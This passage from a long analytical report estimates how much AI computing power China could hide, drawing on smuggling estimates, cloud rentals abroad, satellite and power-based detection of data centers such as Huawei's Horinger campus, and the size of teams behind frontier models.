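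The other development is an allegation much larger than anything in Epoch AI's list. A network around Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, moved about 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*, which relays an investigation by The Information. Faisal (2026), in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*, attributes the same figure to US officials and notes that there were no reports of charges against her.

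Grunewald cannot tell how far these chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the network's total includes the missing 50,000, all allegations together now cover about 410,000 H100e, and if it doesn't, about 520,000. Either figure is 60% to 80% of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling, detected or not. So either investigators find far more than a quarter of the trade, or the trade is bigger than Epoch AI thought. Keeping the 25% rate and adding the new chips to the formula would give 1.2 to 1.4 million. A reasonable analyst would probably raise both the detection rate and the total, and end up somewhere between 660,000 and that. (Some of the 240,000 may also have moved in 2026, after Epoch AI's cutoff.)

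### Counting from the gray market

The second estimate uses evidence from sellers. Chinese law does not forbid selling export-controlled chips, so dealers advertise and talk to journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

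**smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors**

Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips in 2024. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000.

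Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of vendors in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because reporters had counted them less often. It also allowed for much bigger vendors in the months when Washington had banned the H20. The Financial Times reported that vendors sold more than $1 billion worth of banned chips in that period, and that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth.

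The width of the estimated range depends on how closely dealers' sales are assumed to move together. Treating each dealer's volume as independent would make the range too narrow, because high and low guesses would cancel out, while assuming that all dealers sold the same unknown amount would make it too wide. Epoch AI instead assumed one shock shared by the whole market and some variation for each dealer. It estimated about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

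Epoch AI then averaged random draws from its two estimates to get the combined figure of 660,000, giving more weight to the criminal cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is closer to the estimate with less weight because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging draws from two such distributions raises the median. Another common method, which treats the two estimates as independent measurements of one quantity, gives about 600,000, with a 90% range of roughly 270,000 to 1.3 million. The choice of method therefore matters little compared with the inputs.

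The vendor method is poorly suited to finding a secret state project. If a government agency bought chips directly through its own shell companies, the purchases would not appear in a count of shops and would fall within the 18% that Epoch AI added by assumption.

### Three estimates with shared sources

Two other groups published estimates before Epoch AI did. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk added a simulation for 2025.

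| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) | 90% range of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median for the two years together is slightly more than the sum of its medians for each. The CNAS and ChinaTalk figures for 2024 describe the same chips. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100, while Epoch AI treats about a third of them as older, slower A100s in its conversion.

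The estimates differ more in the type of chip than in the number. Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips is 23% above the 378,000 it derives for CNAS and ChinaTalk together, but its total in H100e is almost 50% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report both support this assumption.

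The three totals are close, but they share too much evidence to confirm one another. Zakaria took his 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its vendor counts and volumes for that year from the same source. For 2025, both Epoch AI and Zakaria relied on the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report. Zakaria raised his median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro news broke. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three totals include the error.

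Other kinds of evidence would help more than a fourth simulation. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which banned Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

Financing records are also a source of evidence. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes loan documents, first seen by Bloomberg, for 32 servers with banned Blackwell chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. A Beijing drone distributor had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The distributor pledged them as security for a loan, along with a contract to rent them to the AI developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it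 has no business relationship with the distributor. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

Thirty-two servers usually hold only 256 chips, and nobody outside would have known of them without the loan. The rent is more informative than the number of chips. Bloomberg put it at about 350% above the American rate, which suggests that banned chips are still scarce in China. One disputed contract is weak evidence, but a hidden surplus of millions of chips would be hard to reconcile with such a high rent.

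### From smuggled chips to the whole stock

Smuggling is only one part of what China has, so the uncertainty about it shrinks when analysts add the rest. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Adding the two ends of the smuggling range gives:

**1.2 million + 0.29 million ≈ 1.5 million H100e**

**1.2 million + 1.6 million = 2.8 million H100e**

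Estimates of smuggling vary more than fivefold, but the resulting estimates of the total stock vary less than twofold. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a twofold error in the stock equals only about five months of growth.

This calculation holds the other supply fixed and leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk's ranges for legal purchases and domestic production add up to between 955,000 and 1.67 million H100e. Even if every term were at its lowest or highest at once, the total would range only from 1.2 million to 3.3 million H100e, a spread of about 2.6 times.

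A more serious objection is that the 1.2 million consists largely of chips that are poor for training. These include Huawei's Ascends, whose software has held back large training runs, and Nvidia's H20, which customers use mainly to run finished models. The legal purchases that suit training (A100s, A800s and H800s) come to only about 216,000 H100e. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 500,000 and 1.8 million, so the high estimate is more than three and a half times the low one. This range is more relevant to a hidden frontier training run, and smuggled chips make up most of the total at either end.

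The official Chinese total offers a rough check here too. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision. That is near the bottom of the 1.5 to 2.8 million range and would allow for about 400,000 smuggled H100e. But owners of smuggled chips have strong reasons not to report them, so the number smuggled could be larger.

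The range has moved up since then. IFP estimated in October that smuggled chips make up about 22% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). IFP's total for the end of 2026 is 4.6 million H100e, so about 1 million would be smuggled. Adding the 2.3 million that China will have bought or made by then would put roughly 3.3 million H100e inside China.

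The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000 H100e, is almost nine times the 33,000 H100s that a secret run would need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Gathering that many chips would be the harder task. At 200 to 300 chips an order, a buyer would need more than 100 orders and would end up with a mixture of models that Nvidia would not service. A few large consignments would make a better cluster, but large consignments drew prosecutors' attention in the Supermicro case.

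### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. It rents them from a data center in Malaysia or Japan, sends its data and code over the internet, and gets a trained model back. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, because US export rules governed where the chips were and who owned them. Caijing's article lists the exceptions: companies on US sanctions lists needed a license to rent, and nobody could ship the chips to China or use a shell company to conceal the real customer.

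The known rental deals are large. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the Japanese deal alone provides about 37,000 H100e, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three months.

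Estimates of how much compute China rents vary much more than estimates of how much it smuggles. Zakaria reached about 1 million H100e by adding up known and suspected clusters, then multiplying by a factor for undiscovered arrangements. The most uncertain cluster is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e, the sum of what journalists and companies have reported, and an upper bound of 9 million. For the upper bound, King started from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left 16 million. Subtracting the chips that cloud companies reserve for American AI developers left 11 million, and a further reduction brought the total to 9 million.

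The 9 million figure is the most that Chinese customers could conceivably rent, and it assumes that almost nobody else was renting. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. The higher figure is still useful because it shows how little supply data alone can rule out. To get a tighter bound, an analyst has to know who the customers are.

IFP's October estimate is in line with Zakaria's. It put rented computing power at about 1 million H100e in 2026, or 24% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that IFP forecast 2.8 million rented H100e by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. That forecast assumed that earlier trends would continue, but the American government changed the rules three weeks later.

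Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips abroad. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending signals between China and the data center, but as a reader pointed out, that delay hardly matters for training. The chips in a training run have to exchange data very quickly, but they all sit in the same place, and the engineers who supervise them can be anywhere. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, and people in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese developers now train abroad and run the finished models at home.

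### The Kimi K3 accusation

The most prominent claim about rented chips concerns Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July 2026 and that came close to the best American models. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China's AI progress came from self-reliance and openness, and objected to politicizing trade and technology, but neither point addresses the chips. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training on the outputs of another model, in this case an American one.

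News reports often went further than Kratsios, who said only that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand and had "likely" trained models on them. He did not say that it trained K3 there, and he gave no number of chips and no evidence. Moonshot's own forecasts do suggest that it depends on foreign computing. According to 정, the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access.

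The timing of Kratsios's accusation matters for bounding hidden capability, because he made it about a week after the release, when what Moonshot could do was already evident from the model. US intelligence may have known earlier and kept quiet. But in August the Commerce Department was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

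### What a landlord can see

A government can watch rented chips much more easily than smuggled ones if they are on its territory or it controls their supply. The operator knows who pays, how many machines the customer uses and how much power they draw. The government can demand those records, inspect the building and cut off the customer. The United States does not have these powers over a server in Qingyang, China.

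Until recently the US government made little use of that advantage. As far as King knows, cloud providers do not tell it how much they rent to Chinese customers. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers, and none gave a figure. When the Commerce Department announced new rules on November 16, it did not estimate how much computing power they would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

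The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, and it counts linked data centers together (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, which would take about 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator that follows the rule therefore cannot host a frontier training run for a Chinese customer without the US government knowing. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

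The rule applies when the supplier knows where the computing goes, and Megaspeed's history suggests that this can be hard to establish. Grunewald notes that Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean, but that Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

Even a cloud operator that knows who its customer is doesn't normally know what the customer is computing. A state could train a secret model under the name of an ordinary technology company, on machines the company openly rents. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

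A government would still be taking a considerable risk by training a secret model on chips rented abroad. The model would be on machines that foreigners own and maintain, and the United States could press the operator to switch them off partway through the run. These are strong reasons to use domestic chips for a military project. A state in a hurry might rent chips abroad for its commercial developers and take over their domestic chips for the secret work, which would leave nothing suspicious in the foreign operator's records.

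If the November rule works, rented computing will fall well short of IFP's forecast. Nvidia has told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 정 cites. But the rule may also make the remaining rentals harder to count. Rental contracts used to be legal, so Chinese companies signed them openly, and analysts could add them up from press releases and earnings calls. Any company that keeps renting without a license now has the same reasons for secrecy as a smuggler, so analysts will have to estimate its share by guessing at detection rates, as they do for smuggled chips.

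## Satellite images and power: measuring known data centers and searching for unknown ones

AI chips need buildings that supply them with power and remove their heat. Chip records give analysts a national total, but they don't show where the chips are or how many of them work together. Satellite images can roughly show both for a known site. Finding an unannounced site is much harder, and researchers disagree about whether analysts could find one that a state was trying to hide.

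### Horinger, from the roof down

The most detailed public measurement of a Chinese AI site is of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing power from commercial satellite images and public documents. Huawei never hid the site. Work began in October 2023 with an official ceremony, and Huawei's documents describe servers that it designed mainly for training and running large models.

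The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so Cottier and Bye compared their roofs. The South and West zones had dense rows of cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and another had no visible cooling. AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, and almost all of that power turns into heat, so the North zone probably holds ordinary computers. Excluding it left four buildings that looked complete.

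Cooling equipment of a given type and size removes a fairly predictable amount of heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that its researchers fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, using the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of each unit. Power then follows from a short formula:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

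IT power capacity is the electrical power that a data center can deliver to its computers. The cooling overhead is a factor somewhat above 1 that accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. For the four buildings at Horinger, it gave 286 MW of IT power.

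A finished building can still be empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of use. One image shows what appears to be condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored ghost images surround the fans because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a building-by-building timeline, also treats parked cars as a sign of use and a crane over the roof as a sign of unfinished work. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were running. The fourth should start in late December, three months after a local government announced its completion.

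The rest of the estimate relies on reports and assumptions rather than satellite images. Operators have reportedly filled about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, so Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76%. This reduces it from 286 MW to about 216 MW, or 170 MW counting only the three running buildings. To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

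| Building | Running from | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (expected) | 135 | 37,000 |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus at Wuhu and a site that the company VNET runs at Bayin Ulanqab.

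A site smaller than Colossus 2 could still matter. 81,000 H100e running for 100 days at 35% utilization would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than double what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models. This assumes that Huawei's software could keep so many Ascends working together.

### Where the error comes from

Converting cooling units to megawatts probably adds the most uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it tuned the model on the same reference data it uses to check it, and product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of 2 either way. If the 1.4-fold power error were the only one, the 90% interval for Horinger would run from roughly 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. The published interval is wider, mostly at the low end.

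Building 5 could explain much of the difference. It accounts for half of the running total, and the main evidence that it is in use is an August image of moving fans. The fans show that something inside is producing heat, but not how many racks are full. If the building was still mostly empty, the site had closer to 41,000 H100e.

The choice of chip matters less at Horinger, because Huawei owns the site and had few alternatives to the 910C, but at a secret site it could matter more than any other factor. The next table shows how much computing power 100 MW of IT capacity could support, depending on which chips were installed.

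| Chip | H100e on 100 MW |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 27,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 83,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 120,000 |

The Ascend rows follow from Epoch AI's figures for Horinger. The H100 row assumes 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. The Blackwell row assumes 1.2 kilowatts for the chip alone, multiplied by 1.74, Epoch AI's usual allowance for the equipment around it. Identical roofs could therefore cover from 27,000 to 120,000 H100e depending on the chips, and error in the cooling model would widen that range. A covert project with first choice of the country's smuggled Blackwells would get about two and a half times as much computing capacity from Horinger's power as Huawei does.

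American sites are easier to check because their owners have to file permits. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, with estimates from 139 to 190 MW per building. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated power at 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. A smaller error of this kind might have gone unnoticed at a Chinese site, where there are fewer documents to check against.

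### What owners announce and what they build

Adding up the capacity that owners announce would be an unreliable way to estimate the total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public statements about them.

Khazna is building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from April 3 shows that the builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and part of the foundation was still exposed in late August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026. An analyst who relied on the company's first statements would have counted the site's capacity more than a year too early.

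The other is xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the images gave a fairly accurate estimate. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW. A second substation of about the same size suggested another 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. Cooling equipment gave a much looser estimate of 200 to 500 MW, for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15, and the company removed some of them after public complaints.

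Both cases concern sites whose locations were already known. The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, concludes that satellite images are good for following construction, less useful for monitoring a finished site and badly suited to finding unknown data centers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The author grants that satellites can't see inside the buildings, though images taken during construction sometimes show where the rows of racks will stand.

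### Searching for a site nobody announced

A large undeclared site would go through stages that satellites can see, from cleared land and foundations to a roof, cooling units and a substation. At Horinger, the first building was running 20 months after land clearing began, but Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW data centers in under 12 months. An analyst would have less than a year to notice a site built that fast before it opens.

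Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, often enough to reveal cleared land and new roofs. Counting a data center's cooling fans requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging the whole country once would cost at least $140 million. A government could afford that, and several governments have their own satellites.

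Recognizing the right building is the harder part. Epoch AI looks for a combination of external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, but operators in China often put substations inside buildings. Amazon's standard data centers can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

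Analysts usually start from a tip. The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's researchers then searched one county, found a large patch of cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's. A search works well once analysts have narrowed it to a county, but a secret project would try to keep them from learning where to look.

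Epoch AI's coverage gives a rough idea of how much an open search misses. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the missing capacity belongs to companies that weren't hiding anything from satellites. The figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, has covered the United States best and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Still, it suggests that not finding a Chinese site in public databases is weak evidence that none exists. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, but their success rate is secret.

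### A large load in a very large grid

Electricity is another possible trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each. For ordinary operators Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.4 to cover cooling and other losses. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore need:

**100,000 chips × 1.2 kW × 1.4 ≈ 170 MW**

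The cluster would use slightly more power than one of the large substations at Colossus supplies, or about as much as 150,000 American homes. The engineers who run the local grid would certainly notice it. But China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of about 1,140 GW, and the cluster would add 0.015% to that. A 5% rise in annual demand adds about 57 GW of average load, more than 300 times the cluster's load.

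Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose monitoring energy use, if necessary with grid data obtained through espionage. An analyst who knew how much energy a site received could estimate the number of operations. The paper cites a precedent in economics, where researchers compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the government had exaggerated its GDP. That method can detect discrepancies of whole percentage points, but for a single cluster an analyst would need data from the local substation.

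Smaller runs and more efficient chips draw less power, which makes them harder to detect. The 33,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days need about 55 MW including losses. Scher and Thiergart add that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so a cluster with the same computing power would need about a quarter as much electricity in three years. China's domestic chips are less efficient for now. The same 100,000 H100e in Ascend 910Cs would draw almost 300 MW, so a project that had to rely on Huawei would be easier to detect than one with smuggled Nvidia chips.

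### A thousand ordinary data centers

An undeclared cluster may not need a new building. Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by more than 60 operators, with a total capacity of over 24 GW. That is less than half the 56 GW they count in the United States but more than the total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. About 20 GW more has a planned date, and companies have announced roughly 30 GW beyond that.

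Before this count, published estimates of China's capacity differed 15-fold, compared with roughly twofold for its chips. The authors attribute this to the structure of the industry. ByteDance, the biggest tenant, occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. As a private company, it publishes no annual report. Several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange either, and most of the documents are in Chinese.

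Counts of AI sites are also imprecise. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese institute with government ties that counted more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, including some that operators had only announced. Strider identified projects that would total more than 750 exaflops, seven times the official goal for 2025. As in the Ajman case, a planned project can be a year or more from holding any chips.

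Even a perfect count of buildings would give a poor upper bound on computing power. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 24 GW could supply 20 million H100s, or about 11 million H100e in Ascend 910Cs. China will probably have about 3.3 million H100e on its soil at the end of 2026, so chips limit a secret project, rather than space or power. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, because much of the industry grew up serving many small customers. If a tenth of the 24 GW stood empty, that would be 2.4 GW, or 20 times the IT power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Many of those halls would need new cooling and wiring before they could hold AI servers, and satellite images might show some of that work.

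### Telling what is inside

Analysts can sometimes tell an AI data center from an ordinary one in satellite images. The roofs of Horinger's North and South zones are clearly different, which lets analysts rule out buildings that could not cool a dense cluster. Scher and Thiergart accept that cooling might reveal AI chips, but expect that a determined state could disguise the difference fairly easily, partly because some high-performance chips can run on air cooling. They made that judgment in 2024 and don't support it with a test. The newest chips run hotter, so the difference should be harder to disguise at a large site but still possible to disguise at a small one.

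Wasil and colleagues, like Harithas, think a state could also pass off a data center as another kind of energy-intensive facility. A large aluminum smelter draws several times as much power as the cluster of 100,000 H100s, so a substation big enough for that cluster is, by itself, weak evidence of a data center.

Heat seems a more promising sign, since the power a data center uses leaves it as heat. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly suitable for finding concealed sites because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. The 100 MW planned for the 100,000 square meters at Ajman comes to 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as the midday sun delivers. At night, a building with that much heat coming through its roof would stand out. Infrared images are improving too. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, enough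 to distinguish one hall from the next.

Ordinary buildings also look warm from above. The blogger Andy Masley makes this point against a study that blamed data centers for heating the land around them. Satellites measure surface temperature, and a large roof is hotter than the field it replaced whether or not there are computers under it. Cooling towers also carry away much of a data center's heat as water vapor, so the roof may be cooler than the power consumption suggests. No one has publicly shown that infrared images can pick out an unknown AI site among factories and warehouses. Until someone does, analysts should treat a warm building only as a reason to look closer.

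### Beijing Military City

Underground construction hides a building's roof from satellites, and one Chinese site has prompted speculation about what is being built below ground. On January 30, 2025, the Financial Times published satellite images of a construction site of about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Guards kept the newspaper's reporters away. AsiaNews (2025) reported that large-scale work began in mid-2024 with deep holes, which military experts took to be for bunkers to protect China's military leaders in a war. Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, also interpreted the site as a command bunker, according to Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*.

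Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also shelter a data center for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He noted that the site has plenty of room, a good excuse for heavy security and a lake that could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. He compared it with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, which he put at 92 acres. That figure matches the 4 million square feet of floor space Meta announced, but the land is far larger. Webster also wrote that a preliminary, non-specialist look had turned up no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the Beijing site.

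A command bunker would explain the digging and the guards as well as a secret data center would. China already has underground command centers, including one in the same part of Beijing that state television showed in 2017, according to Asia Times. An analyst who thought there was a 2% chance of a secret data center at a new military complex should still put it at about 2% after learning that this one has deep holes and guards. The size of the site isn't evidence of a data center either, because a cluster of 100,000 chips would fit in a small corner of it.

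Power and cooling would be better evidence. A command post needs electricity, but probably nothing close to 170 MW. A new substation of that size or a row of cooling towers would make Webster's idea much more likely, and years of detailed images without either would make it less likely. His remark that China would conceal any evidence weakens this test. If a secret data center would leave no signs at all, the lack of signs doesn't count against it, but the images also give no reason to believe it exists.

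The claim would also barely change the bound, because any chips under Beijing Military City would have come from the same national stock as those at Horinger. If the data center exists, outsiders have misjudged where some of China's chips are and how they are used, but the total stays the same.

### Training across several sites

Webster assumes that a project would want one enormous campus, because spreading chips over distant sites slows training. If the slowdown is small, a state doesn't need a conspicuous site.

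In a large training run, each group of chips processes a different portion of the data and works out how the model should change. The groups then average their changes and repeat the process. Within one building, they do this at every step over very fast links, but the links between cities are slower. Developers can install more capacity between sites, as Google did when it trained its Gemini models across several data centers, exchanging updates at every step. Alternatively, each site can train alone for many steps before averaging, which reduces traffic but can make training less efficient.

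Scher and Thiergart describe replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. They assume, for illustration, that this requires 30% more chip time, which the state could provide by running for 130 days instead of 100 or by using 26 sites instead of 20. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, nine such sites would be enough even with this penalty. Each would use 6 MW, compared with about 24 MW for the average facility in SemiAnalysis's count.

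The most recent figure for the penalty is much lower. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* reports that a Chinese research network, which opened on December 3, 2025, connects computing sites across 1,243 miles at 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a vendor and its blog is a weak source, and a figure for a test network may not apply to a frontier training run, which puts much more strain on the links. There is therefore still little evidence outside Google of efficient training at frontier scale over such distances.

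But the exact penalty for splitting a training run across sites hardly affects how much capability a state could hide. Raising it from 2% to 30% changes the run's compute by less than a third, while outsiders' estimates of China's total compute stock are uncertain by a factor of about two. Only a several-fold penalty would rule out a distributed project. The sites would also need good network connections, but that should be no great obstacle in China, where state-owned telecom carriers hold a third of data center capacity.

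### Can a frontier-scale site stay hidden?

A large data center is hard to hide because it needs land, months of construction, a large power connection and a way to get rid of heat. Wasil and colleagues believe that satellites and energy data can plausibly detect large-scale AI infrastructure, especially when used together. Epoch AI notes that larger data centers are more likely to attract reports because they matter more and take up more space. Even Scher and Thiergart, who are pessimistic about searches, call 100,000 H100s in one data center a large and probably detectable quantity.

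Researchers who are pessimistic about detection mostly consider a different kind of project, one split across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000, and that covertly arranging a few hundred megawatts of power in total would be difficult but feasible. They recommend tracking the chips instead, because fewer than 20 factories make them and a treaty would probably limit them anyway. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite and infrared images as supplementary methods, too limited or too easy to circumvent to rely on. They add that the success of decentralized training also weakens on-site inspections, since inspectors need to know where to go.

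Both sides are probably right about the case they have in mind: satellites would reveal a new campus with 100,000 chips but could miss a run spread over existing halls. They disagree about how large a run a secret project would need. In 2024 most people expected frontier runs to keep growing, which would have forced a covert project into ever larger sites. The small training runs that Anthropic disclosed support the pessimists, since a site of about 55 MW could do one in 100 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW. Matching Grok 4 in the same time would take about 280 MW, which even a well-organized state would struggle to hide at one site.

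Baker and colleagues argue that a state hiding a data center underground or inside another kind of facility would pay more and need to let more people into the secret. An underwater data center would probably require one of the few companies that have built one. Baker and colleagues put more trust in people who know about the site, as whistleblowers, interviewees or intelligence sources, than in any image of it.

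## People and publications: who moves, who goes quiet and what leaks

Most people who work on a large AI project had public careers before they joined it. AI researchers put their names on papers, list their employers online and change jobs, so an analyst can follow many of them without spies or satellites. Their movements can suggest that a rival has started a project, but they are little help in estimating how many chips it has or how good its models are.

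### How many people would have to keep the secret

The credits on published models give a rough idea of the team a covert project would need.

| Model | People credited | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek R1 | 194 | 18 core contributors |
| OpenAI o1 | 265 | not given |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 483 | includes marketing, design and leadership staff |

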